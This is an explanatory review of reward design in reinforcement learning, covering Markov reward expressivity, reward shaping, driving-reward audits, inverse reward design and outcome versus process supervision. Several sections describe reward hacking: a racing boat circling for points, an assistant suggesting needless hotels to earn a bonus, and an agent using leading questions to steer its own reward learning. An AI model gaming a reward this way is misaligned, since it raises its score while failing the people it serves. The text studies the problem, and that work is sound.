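Two years before this result appeared at a conference, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had approached the question from the designer's side. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and can convey it to a learner, Bob, only through a Markov reward. She might define the task in three ways:

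- as a set of acceptable policies, each of which must earn a higher expected return than every unacceptable one
- as an ordering of policies, perhaps from great to dangerous, with some left unranked
- as an ordering of trajectories, such as "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or failing that reach a halfway point within twenty"

A late judgement belongs to the third kind, since the traveller scores trips and never sees the policy that produced them.

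Abel and colleagues proved that for each kind there are tasks that no Markov reward can express. Their main counterexample reverses the hotel problem, so that Bob must choose *different* actions in two situations. In a summary for Google DeepMind's website, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) give a more visual example, a robot that must go all the way round a grid, either clockwise or anticlockwise. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the robot was already going, which can't be determined from its position alone.

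Another counterexample involves two policies that differ only in a situation Bob never reaches. Their returns are always equal, so no reward can rank one above the other. Bowling and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that policies with identical results should count as equally good. That seems right for a traveller's score. She might well object to an assistant that would have lied to her if the hotel had been full, but if the hotel had rooms, she couldn't learn this from the trip.

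Abel and colleagues also found an algorithm that decides whether a suitable reward exists and, if so, produces one. For a set of acceptable policies it works as follows:

1. For each acceptable policy, calculate how often it takes each action in each state, counting later visits for less. Its expected return is these frequencies multiplied by the unknown rewards and added up.
2. List the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state, and calculate the same frequencies for them.
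3. Search for rewards that give all the acceptable policies the same return and put them ahead of every fringe policy by as wide a margin as possible. If the widest margin is zero, no suitable reward exists.

Step 3 is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. Checking the fringe is enough because a series of single-state improvements leads from any unacceptable policy to the best one. The series must pass through the fringe before entering the acceptable set, so every policy outside the set does worse than those inside. In the hotel problem, the fringe is the two mismatched trips. The two matching trips must have equal totals, and since all four rewards appear once in each pair of trips, the margin can't rise above zero.

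The researchers then tested how common such failures are. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies, usually in an environment with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. The share that had a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, and rose when those policies only had to beat the rest and didn't have to tie with each other. So the failures aren't confined to specially built puzzles. But people don't choose their goals at random, so these shares don't measure how often human satisfaction would lack a suitable reward.

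In a second experiment, a simulated agent crossed a small grid with a goal in one cell and a fire in another, and 35% of its moves slipped sideways. The algorithm constructed a reward for two very cautious policies. Over 50 runs, agents trained on this reward quickly learned one of those policies. Agents trained on the usual reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, learned slightly different behaviour. Agents can therefore learn well from a constructed reward, at least when the designer already knows exactly which behaviour is acceptable.

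### Was the state badly chosen?

A defender of the hypothesis can reply that these counterexamples come from a poor choice of state. If the state in the second town included the first hotel, a fixed reward for each state and action would work. Bowling and colleagues cite later work by Abel's group that removes the two-action counterexample in this way. A language model's state already contains the whole conversation, including the first booking.

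The reply is correct, but it makes the hypothesis much weaker. Once the state holds the entire history, the first four conditions are enough and the condition on time rules nothing out. The remaining practical question is how small a state is sufficient.

A small record of past events is often enough. If ten hotels must all match, the system only has to track whether the trip has just begun or is so far all beach, all city or mixed, which is four possibilities instead of 1,024. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes a general device for this, with a limited number of internal states that change as events occur and determine the reward. Such a device can't express goals that depend on an unlimited count, such as how many times an agent has visited a place. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020) argues that history-dependent tasks may be the norm in practice, and presents a method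 for learning the device by experiment. *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (Hyde and Santos, 2024) also presents a method for learning one from data, without a list of which events matter, and tests it in two simulated worlds.

All of this assumes that the system observes some trace of the relevant events. *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) gives an example in which each image shows where an agent is but not which items it has already visited. Remembering earlier images would supply the missing information. But memory would not help the assistant if the traveller had booked her first hotel on another website and never mentioned it. The assistant would see the same conversation whether she was staying at the beach or in the city. If half of such travellers are at the beach, either choice for the second hotel satisfies half of them.

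The reward in this example is well defined. Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to cases where the designer observes more than the agent does, and here the traveller's score would be correct every time. The assistant would still average 0.5 until it learned to ask where she was staying. Her father's bad knee poses the same kind of problem, but the assistant has less reason to ask about it.

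### Several rewards at once

Another option is to replace the single reward with several. A self-driving taxi has to be safe, punctual and economical, and it isn't obvious that one scale can measure all three. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) studies systems with several rewards, each of which must reach its own minimum.

This works for the hotels. The first reward gives +1 for a beach hotel in the first town and −1 for one in the second. The second reward does the opposite, and city hotels earn 0 under both. A trip is acceptable if neither total is below 0.

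| Trip | First total | Second total | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beach, beach | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| City, city | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Beach, city | 1 | −1 | No |
| City, beach | −1 | 1 | No |

Every choice again has fixed rewards, but the minimums can express requirements that adding rewards alone could not. Miura proved that some set of rewards and minimums exists for any set of acceptable policies that never act at random, provided that no unacceptable policy visits the same states and takes the same actions equally often as an acceptable one. The proof may require as many rewards as there are unacceptable policies.

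The restriction to policies without randomness matters because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Miura's minimums apply to average totals, so a random policy can meet them without ever satisfying anyone. For example, an assistant could pick the first hotel by a coin flip and always book the opposite style in the second town. Both totals would average 0, which meets the minimums.

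Minimums also have a theoretical drawback. They can break independence, as the limit on the father's risk did. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare ways to represent goals and list several that can express more than a Markov reward can. One is *satisficing*, accepting anything good enough, which is perhaps the closest to what people ordinarily mean by being satisfied. They mark it as unknown whether satisficing goals suit the efficient step-by-step calculations that make Markov rewards convenient.

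### Existing, stating and learning

A proof that some reward exists leaves open how to construct it. Bowling and colleagues give a procedure for constructing one from a person's preferences. It first ranks every possible step, both alone and repeated, from worst to best. For each one, it then finds the odds at which the person would be indifferent between it and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. This is practical for a few dozen possible steps, but in a conversation every message the assistant could send is a possible step, and nobody could answer that many questions.

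The designer also needs to know the environment. Abel and colleagues describe two environments in which the same action has opposite effects. Each has a suitable reward for the task, but no single reward based on the state works in both. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) explains that any reward function and discount together imply a ranking of trajectories. A designer who writes down the wrong numbers therefore still gets a ranking, with no sign that it differs from the one the traveller would give.

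If the reward is learned from scores, nobody has to specify it. Strictly speaking, the scores don't have to be split into rewards for single steps either. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a person's score on whole trajectories without assuming that it can be split this way, and the agent still aims to maximise the average score. The learning rule in the Lisbon example also uses only the total score.

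Without fixed rewards, a system cannot pool evidence from different trips. If every hotel had its own reward, each trip that included a beach hotel in the fourth town would help to estimate that hotel's reward. If satisfaction can depend on the whole history in any way, a trip is evidence only about its own history, and someone who took one ten-stop trip a month would need 85 years to try all 1,024 possible histories.

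## Writing a reward function by hand

A designer who can't wait for thousands of travellers' scores can write the reward by hand. The designer still has to find a correct reward, if one exists, and the obvious candidate is hard to learn from. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that a reward that matches the task exactly is often just 1 for success and 0 for everything else. Driving has the same problem. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) note in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that much of a drive's value depends on whether the car arrives, and it may arrive hours after the decisions that mattered.

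Designers therefore add rewards for behaviour that usually leads to success, such as staying in the middle of the lane. This is called *reward shaping*, and the agent learns from the true reward plus a *shaping reward* that comes earlier and more often. Because the agent maximises the sum, it will give up some true reward if it gains more shaping reward in return. The reward function in one driving paper penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Knox and colleagues warn that shaping can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent can reach, and the designer may notice only the faster learning. They summarise the advice of the standard textbooks as "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them".

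### Bonuses that cancel out

Suppose an assistant plans a trip in three messages. Under plan A, it asks whether anyone has trouble walking, suggests a hotel, and books it. The traveller later gives the trip a score of 8. Under plan B, it suggests a hotel, suggests another, and then books without asking about walking. The traveller later gives this trip a 6. With a discount of 0.9 per step, a score that arrives with the third message is multiplied by 0.81, so plan A's return is 6.48 and plan B's is 4.86.

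To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 2 for every hotel suggestion. Plan A gains 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, for a total of 8.28. Plan B gains 2 + 1.8 = 3.8, for a total of 8.66, so the assistant will now learn Plan B, even though it is the worse plan.

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a way to avoid this, *potential-based shaping*. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which represents how promising the state looks. The shaping reward for moving from *s* to the next state *s′* is

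F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Let the potential be 2 for each hotel suggested so far, and 0 once the episode is over:

| Plan | Potentials, start to end | F at each step | Discounted sum of F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 2, 0 | 0, 1.8, −2 | 0 + 1.62 − 1.62 = 0 |
| B | 0, 2, 4, 0 | 1.8, 1.6, −4 | 1.8 + 1.44 − 3.24 = 0 |

The assistant still gets an early reward for each suggestion, but loses it at the end. The returns stay at 6.48 and 4.86, so plan A remains the best.

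This works for any potential. In the discounted sum, each intermediate state's potential appears once with a plus sign, when the agent enters the state, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. The two cancel, and only the ends remain:

F₁ + γF₂ + γ²F₃ = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Every plan starts from the same state and the final potential is 0, so shaping changes every plan's return by the same amount. An arbitrary bonus can change some plans' returns more than others.

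The ideal potential is the true value of each state under the best policy. The true reward plus F is then 0 for the best action and negative for a worse one, so the agent learns of a mistake immediately. But a designer who knew those values would not need to train the agent. A poor guess at the potential may slow learning, though it leaves the best policy unchanged.

Potential-based shaping can't replace a late judgement. If the designer drops the traveller's score because it takes a month to arrive, the shaping rewards alone give every plan the same return, so they can't teach the assistant to prefer one plan over another. An arbitrary bonus for each hotel suggested would only teach it to suggest more hotels.

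### When a higher reward means a worse result

An assistant that suggests needless hotels to collect the bonus is *reward hacking*. It raises the specified reward while doing worse at the goal the reward was meant to represent. In a well-known case, a boat in a racing game circled to collect points instead of following the course.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It compares the true reward with a *proxy*, the reward that the agent actually maximises. Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π. The two rewards are *hackable* if the agent could adopt some pair of policies π and π′ for which

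J_true(π) < J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′)

Switching from π′ to π would raise the proxy and lower the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, and raising it can never lower the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot either always or never cleans each room. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

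Even the first proxy fails once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, while another cleans the kitchen every time and the attic nine times out of ten. The proxy scores them 1 and 0.9, but they are worth 1 and 1.9 to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. If the agent can choose any probabilities for its actions, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards rates every policy equally. This remains true even if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum, or only those that are nearly deterministic. For a finite list of policies, a useful proxy that differs from the true reward may exist, as with the first cleaning robot. The stricter result is the relevant one for language models, because they choose words partly at random. The proof covers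 environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the latest step.

A hackable proxy will not necessarily lead to hacking, because the definition covers what could happen. Skalse and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on hand-made proxies caused hacking in five of nine settings. They also concede that their definition is arguably too strict, since it counts good policies that an agent would almost never find while pursuing the proxy. They recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a safe setting, then checking the policy before releasing it.

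*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, proposes a looser definition of hacking, meant to fit realistic cases. It starts from a reference policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Hacking occurs if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition to prove when a corrected reward is safe. If travellers' scores average 6 before training on a proxy and 6.5 afterwards, no hacking has occurred under this definition, even if other available plans would have scored 7.

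### Eight checks on rewards for driving

To examine how researchers write rewards in practice, Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, including every one they could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They reconstructed the full task for ten of these, mostly by writing to the papers' authors. They then applied eight checks. Failing one of the first four indicates a fault in the reward, while failing one of the last four is only a warning.

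| Check | What counts as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward guides behaviour without a guarantee that this is harmless | 13 of 19 papers used shaping, and 2 more arguably did; of the 8 examined closely, none offered a guarantee |
| 2. Preference order | The reward ranks two drives differently from nearly everyone | 7 of 9 |
| 3. Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more risk than people would | 9 of 9 |
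| 4. Loopholes | The reward encourages bad behaviour that an agent can learn | No blatant cases, one subtle one |
| 5. Missing outcomes | The reward ignores something that matters | No count |
| 6. Redundant outcomes | The reward counts the same outcome twice | No count |
| 7. Trial and error | The designer adjusts the reward until the agent performs well | 8 of the 8 that described their process |
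| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the task | 9 of 10 |

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. One of the rewards came from CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 0.00002 for total collision damage, and 2 each for being fully on the pavement or in the opposite lane. For a one-kilometre route, with a crash at 60 km/h in the opposite lane, the returns are:

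- crash halfway: 500 + 3 − 0.00002 − 2 = 501
- stay parked: 0
- arrive safely: 1,000 + 3 = 1,003

An agent that maximised this reward would rather crash than stay parked.

Two of the nine rewards passed this test, so the third check measures how much risk they allow. In one reward, for crossing a junction, a crash earns −10.1, staying put −1 and a safe crossing 0.8. If *p* is the chance of a safe crossing, driving and staying put are equally good when 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1, which gives p = 0.83. So driving earns more on average than staying put until the car crashes in about one in six attempts. Even under the most cautious of the nine rewards, driving would still earn more than not driving for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as the researchers' estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17. The researchers had to assume distances and speeds in some cases, and one of the nine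 tasks was a racing video game, but gaps this large don't depend on those details.

A realistic penalty for crashing could teach a car that is just starting to learn never to move, but Knox and colleagues say the penalty can start small and rise to its true value as the car improves. The leniency is then a temporary form of shaping. The labour involved is a separate difficulty. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive method for validating driving rewards, and describes looking for loopholes by hand as impractical in a task this complex.

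In the driving study, Knox and colleagues tried rewarding progress by the fraction of the route covered. This gives the same expected reward to a taxi that always stops halfway and to one that cancels half its trips but completes the rest, although the researchers much prefer the second. Passenger experience was even harder to define, because late braking can frighten a passenger even when the car was never in danger. They suggest that whether a passenger uses the service again may be a better measure than a survey. But in the companion trial, people's wish to return rose as their enjoyment fell.

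The second check needs only a few trips that people would clearly rank, so it is practical even when scores arrive late. A designer who gave a trip planner 1 point per booking could compare a week at home with a fully booked week in which the father falls on a steep street. The reward function ranks the fully booked week higher, so the designer can see that it is wrong without waiting a month for scores.

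### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

Trial and error, the seventh check, is also the norm outside driving. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. To see how this method goes wrong, they ran a study with 30 people from four American research universities. Most were doctoral students, and all had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research.

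The task took place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An agent had 200 steps, and its goal was to spend as many of them as possible not hungry. It was hungry unless it had eaten on the previous step, it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Each participant had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The participants who designed the ten best agents received a $10 bonus.

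The true measure, 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise, would have worked with every available algorithm, but 97% of participants added shaping. For 53% of participants, the best policy under their reward did not match the best policy for the task in at least one layout. The rewards of 83% worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% had rewards that still worked when the two were in opposite corners.

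The main cause was that participants rated how good each state was and forgot that the agent adds up the ratings. One participant gave −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, earning 0.3 a step, even though each number looks sensible on its own. To eat, the agent must walk to the food. There it earns 1 a step for about ten steps until it gets thirsty, then it loses 1 a step walking back to the water. If the walk takes nine steps each way, the whole round trip earns roughly 0.13 a step.

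The other problem was *overfitting*. A reward is overfitted to a learning algorithm if it gives better results than an alternative with that algorithm but worse results across a wider range of algorithms and settings. This happens because a designer who tries several rewards with one algorithm keeps whichever produces the best agent, and that reward may have done best because it suited that particular algorithm. For example, Booth and colleagues suggest that large rewards may prevent learning from stabilizing when the algorithm also makes large adjustments after each step.

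They tested this by training agents with 5,196 reward functions and ranking the functions by how well the agents did. When they changed the discount from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking had almost no correlation (0.07) with the old one. In the study with people, 22 participants tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts. Of these, 15 had overfitted. Booth and colleagues counted a submitted reward as overfitted if a reward the participant had tried and rejected did much better with any of three standard algorithms. One participant rejected a reward that scored 138,092 with one of these algorithms and submitted one that scored 1,031. The researchers used standard settings rather than the participants' own, so the chosen rewards transferred badly but may still have been good choices for the algorithm the participants were using.

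Booth and colleagues recommend writing two rewards, one that defines the task and one that helps a particular algorithm learn it. Their study covers a single small task with a known measure of success. The designer of a trip planner must wait a month for such a measure, and so would have to adjust the reward based on a quicker impression of how the assistant is doing.

### Treating the stated reward as evidence

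If designers make mistakes this often, a system might do better not to take their rewards literally. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat the stated reward as evidence about what the designer wants. They assume she chose it because it produced good behaviour in the situations she had in mind, so it may be weak evidence of what she wants in other situations.

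Suppose a designer tests a trip planner only in flat towns. Her reward gives points for a view and a low price, and doesn't mention hills. The method works as follows:

1. Work out how the planner behaves in the flat towns under the stated reward.
2. List possible true rewards. Here there are two, one in which steep streets don't matter and one in which a steep street costs 5 points.
3. For each possible true reward, calculate how likely the designer would have been to write the stated one. This probability is proportional to exp(βv), where *v* is how well the planner's behaviour in the flat towns scores on that true reward, and β represents the designer's skill.
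4. Combine these probabilities with how plausible each true reward was beforehand, using Bayes' rule.
5. In a new town, choose a plan in light of all the true rewards that remain plausible.

In step 3, the probabilities of all the rewards she might have written must add up to 1. If β is 1 and she had only two rewards to choose from, one leading to behaviour worth 3 and the other to behaviour worth 1, she would write the better one with probability 0.88. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, applied to a choice between rewards.

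The flat towns contain no steep streets, so the stated reward leaves both possibilities equally plausible. Suppose that in Lisbon the hilltop hotel scores 3 if hills don't matter and −2 if they do, while the station hotel scores 2 either way. A planner that takes the reward literally picks the hilltop hotel, while one that maximises the worst-case score picks the station hotel, even though nobody told it about hills.

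Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot whose reward covered dirt, grass and a target, then put it on new maps where 5% of the squares were lava. The robot that used their method entered the lava much less often than one that took the reward literally. It did worse when a classifier first sorted the ground into familiar types and mistook some lava for the target. A robot this cautious also avoids good surprises, such as a pot of gold. The researchers expect that using the method well will depend mainly on asking the designer follow-up questions.

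In those tests, the researchers either drew the stated rewards at random or picked them themselves. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) tested a related idea with 30 people on a grid task and 60 on a simulated robot arm. Participants wrote either one reward for all the environments or a separate reward for each, and the method then combined the separate rewards. Writing separate rewards took 51% less time on average, and in new environments the gap between the resulting behaviour and the best possible behaviour was 70% smaller. The advantage largely disappeared when every environment contained everything that mattered, because each separate reward was then as hard to write as the joint one. Participants also saw the path they were supposed to produce, so they never had to work out what they wanted.

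The method has demanding requirements. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states that the system must know which rewards the designer could have chosen and how it would behave under each. The designer's reward must also work roughly as intended in the situations she tests. Booth and colleagues' results partly support this assumption, since most of their participants' rewards worked in the easy layouts. But those participants made the same systematic error of rating each state without considering how the ratings would add up, while the original method assumes that designers' errors are independent.

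Writing a reward function by hand is also harder when satisfaction is known only later. A designer who watches a robot cross a grid can see whether it went the right way. When she reads a travel plan, she can't yet see whether travellers will like it, so her reward is evidence of what she predicts they will like.

### Whose reward, and who should study it

Yoav Goldberg, a researcher in natural language processing, objects to the way reinforcement learning models reward as part of the environment. *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?*, a blog post supporting his view, begins with the textbook diagram, in which the environment responds to each action with a new state and a reward. Goldberg thinks this puts the reward in the wrong place. A steep street in Lisbon, for example, becomes good or bad only when somebody evaluates it. In their paper on the field's dogmas, Abel and colleagues make the related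 complaint that researchers concentrate on modelling environments and neglect agents.

In their textbook, Sutton and Barto count only what an agent can change at will as part of the agent, so a reward computed inside a robot's own body still belongs to the environment. Otherwise the robot could give itself a high reward. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* describes a subtler version of this danger, in which an agent that acts while still learning its reward may steer the learning towards a reward that is easier to earn. A trip planner could do this by asking leading questions until the traveller said they wanted whatever was easiest to book. The paper's remedy is to make the learning depend only on facts the agent cannot influence.

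Another common response is to give the agent *intrinsic* rewards, for instance for encountering something it failed to predict. The blog post argues that these rewards don't explain human curiosity. People soon stop watching television static, even though it is unpredictable.

Goldberg's objection seems strongest for people and animals, who evaluate things for themselves. A travel assistant, however, is supposed to serve the traveller's evaluation, and the traveller is part of the assistant's environment. The objection still points to an omission in the diagram, which shows a number arriving but not the person who must form a judgement before there is a number to send.

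Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepts the usual framework but complains that too few people work on designing the reward functions it needs. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he predicts that AI research will shift from language models back to reinforcement-learning agents, and asks which reward functions, if any, would produce capable agents that don't ruthlessly seek power. In a companion post, *Reward Function Design*, he suggests studying human social instincts, which he takes as evidence that such reward functions can exist. His question applies even if his prediction is wrong, because developers already train language models with reinforcement learning.

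One commenter asked how this differs from existing work on inferring rewards from people's behaviour. The reply was that such work is part of the field, as are curiosity and reward shaping. Another exchange was about whether to design an agent's motivations instead of its rewards. Someone who could write the right motivation as code could use it as the reward, but the agent might still learn a different goal that earned the same reward in training. It is also unclear why the agent would need to learn the motivation from rewards if it were already written in code.

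Mathewson is more pessimistic about writing rewards by hand. He argues that reinforcement learning will not work in the real world if somebody has to define a reward before an agent can enter each new environment.

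## Finding which actions earned a late judgement

Suppose an assistant puts together weekend breaks, each with two of three activities: a boat trip (A), a cooking class (B) and a museum tour (C). Travellers give breaks with A and B a 7, breaks with B and C a 5, and breaks with A and C a 6. If each activity adds a fixed amount to the score, then

- A + B = 7
- B + C = 5
- A + C = 6

Adding the three equations counts every activity twice, so A, B and C together are worth 18 / 2 = 9. Subtracting each pair's total from 9 gives C = 2, A = 4 and B = 3. The scores for whole breaks therefore determine the cooking class's share, even though nobody scored the class by itself.

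Real travellers disagree and have good and bad luck, so no set of shares fits every score exactly. A developer can instead choose the shares that minimise the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual scores. This is *least-squares regression*, and with enough scores the luck averages out.

More scores help only if the breaks vary. If the assistant always books A and B together, the scores show only that the pair is worth 7. Shares of 4 and 3 fit as well as shares of 7 and 0, and more breaks of the same kind wouldn't separate them. This doesn't matter while the assistant keeps booking both, but if it considers dropping the cooking class to save money, it can't tell whether the score will fall by 3 or stay the same. To find out, the developer would have to let it occasionally book one activity without the other.

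### Step-by-step feedback in mathematics

A developer could avoid having to work out which actions earned a late judgement by collecting a score for every step. Feedback on each step is *process supervision*, while a single score for the result is *outcome supervision*. Researchers first compared the two on mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer and a person can check each line.

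In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained language models to solve grade-school word problems. A model that learned only from whether its final answers were right got 23.5% of the problems wrong, against 22.3% for one that learned to imitate human solutions line by line. Errors in reasoning differed much more. Among solutions with a correct answer, 12.4% contained a faulty step under the best method that trained directly on final answers, compared with 3.8% under the best process-based method. Using a reward model trained only on final-answer labels reduced the rate from 12.4% to 5.5%. That reward model's scores agreed more closely with people's judgements of single steps than with the labels it was trained on, so it had learned much of the credit assignment without labels for individual steps.

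A year later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer advantage for process supervision on harder problems. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and the researchers used the resulting reward model to pick the best of many solutions to each test problem. It picked a correct one 78.2% of the time. On recent exam questions, it scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers. The two models had learned from different solutions, so the researchers also ran a smaller comparison on identical ones, with a large model replacing the human labellers. Process supervision did better at every amount of data. The researchers tested the reward models only on choosing between finished solutions, and did not use them to train the model that wrote the solutions.

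Developers have since found ways to do without the human labels. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) cites methods that learn directly from final answers and several that produce step feedback automatically. The automatic feedback methods restart the model from the middle of a solution, let it finish many times, and use the results to estimate how good the last step before the restart was.

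Jia and colleagues also proved that it matters which estimate becomes the reward. Rewarding each step with its value, meaning the average return from that step onward, can teach the wrong behaviour. Suppose one route through two towns earns 5 and then 0, and another earns 0 and then 4. The step values are 5 and 0 on the better route, which total 5, but 4 and 4 on the worse route, which total 8 because the 4 is counted at both steps. Advantages don't have this fault. If the model takes each route half the time, the average return from the start is 4.5, so the first step has an advantage of +0.5 on the better route and −0.5 on the worse one, and the second steps have an advantage of zero.

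None of this transfers easily to the Lisbon trip. A computer can finish a proof from line three a hundred times, but we can't restart the conversation from message three that many times and send the same traveller to Lisbon after each one.

### When one score is enough

The mathematics experiments did not settle whether outcome supervision is inherently worse or whether the algorithms made poor use of it. Jia and colleagues studied this question for a fixed set of past trajectories, each with only a total score. They fit rewards for single steps with the regression described above, then used these rewards to predict how well a new policy would do.

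The prediction can be reliable only if the old trajectories contain what the new policy will do. The *coverage coefficient*, C, measures this. It is the largest ratio, across all situations and actions, of how often the new policy reaches a situation and takes an action to how often the old policy did. If the new policy always books something that the old policy booked one time in five, C is at least 5. If the new policy books A without B and the old one never did, C is infinite.

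A stricter measure would compare whole trajectories. Suppose a trip has ten two-way choices, the old policy made each by a coin flip, and the new policy always makes the same ten. The new policy's trip came up once in 1,024 old trips, so the ratio for whole trajectories is 1,024. For each single choice the ratio is only 2. Jia and colleagues proved that the smaller number is the one that counts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the predicted return of a new policy is at most a constant times

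H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R| / δ) / n)

H is the number of steps, n the number of scored trajectories, and |R| the number of candidate reward functions. Halving the error takes four times as many trajectories, and the number needed grows with H³, not exponentially.

This is surprising because errors in the fitted rewards could cancel. The rewards for the first half of a trip might be 2 points too high and those for the second half 2 points too low, so every total looks right. The proof uses the fact that what happens next depends only on the current state. Trips with different first halves pass through the same middle state and then continue into different second halves. If the error varied between first halves, some combinations would not cancel, and the regression would have shown the mismatch. An error that is the same for every first half can remain, but it also cancels under the new policy.

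Jia and colleagues conclude that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms. The theorem assumes that the score is a sum of fixed rewards for single steps, that the true reward function is among those considered, and that C is small. The last assumption usually fails for chatbots. When the state is the whole conversation so far, only one route leads to each state, so covering a step means covering everything before it. Jia and colleagues point this out for language models that choose one word-piece at a time. In the ten-choice example, C rises from 2 back to 1,024.

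### What the missing step scores cost

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, worked out how many trajectories are needed when only the total reward of each is known. If each step earns between 0 and 1 and C is constant, getting within ε of the best return over H steps takes on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories. They gave an algorithm that needs no more than this, apart from logarithmic factors, and proved that no algorithm can do with fewer in the worst case. With a reward for every step, the corresponding lower bound is H³/ε², which is 20 times smaller for a trip with 20 steps. The hard case in their proof has only two actions per step and no chance events, so the difference comes entirely from adding H rewards into one total.

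The H⁴ here can't be compared directly with the H³ that follows from Jia and colleagues' theorem, because the two papers measure returns on different scales. Jia and colleagues assume that a trajectory's return is between 0 and 1, while Ren and Xie allow it to be as high as H. Dividing Ren and Xie's rewards by H turns H⁴/ε² into H²/ε², which is lower than H³/ε². The settings still differ, because Jia and colleagues also allow a single step to account for the entire return.

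In this theory, comparisons between pairs of trajectories are nearly as good as scores. Ren and Xie found the same dependence on H when people only choose the better of two trajectories, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula, although the constants can be much larger.

Finding the right actions can take far more trips if the score isn't a sum. Suppose a trip involves 20 yes-or-no choices, each with one right answer. If every right answer adds a point and chance doesn't affect the score, 21 trips are enough to find all the answers: one to start from, and one for each choice with only that choice reversed. Now suppose the traveller is satisfied only if all 20 choices are right. A random trip succeeds on average once in 1,048,576 attempts, and each failure rules out only one combination. Ren and Xie proved that any method needs more than 2¹⁸ (262,144) scored trips to guarantee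 an average success rate within 1/8 of the best. With feedback on each step, a single trip would reveal all the answers, since a wrong choice shows that the other one is right.

This is a worst case, in which the old trips were close to random. If an existing assistant already gets each choice right 95% of the time, about 36% of its trips succeed, and a developer can learn a good deal about each choice by comparing successes with failures. Rewarding the number of right choices instead does not solve the problem. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) gives the example of a 100-step process in which each step is right 99% of the time. On average 99 steps are right, but the whole process is correct only 37% of the time.

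An assistant that chooses its next trips based on earlier scores can fill gaps in its own data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for this case. When the total return lies between 0 and 1, the number of trips it needs grows with H³/ε² times a measure of how many situations and actions there are to cover. The algorithm has to estimate the rewards and plan at the same time. An agent that fits the rewards first can get stuck, because a mistaken reward model may lead it only to situations where the mistake never shows.

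Chen and colleagues also constructed a family of two-step problems in which learning from totals takes exponentially more episodes than learning from step rewards. Each action has d numerical features, and the rewards depend on them in an unknown way. Doubling d roughly quadruples the number of episodes needed with step rewards, but squares the minimum number needed with totals alone. This doesn't contradict their algorithm's guarantee, because there are too many actions here to cover one by one. The learner has to exploit the pattern that connects them, which totals can hide even over two steps.

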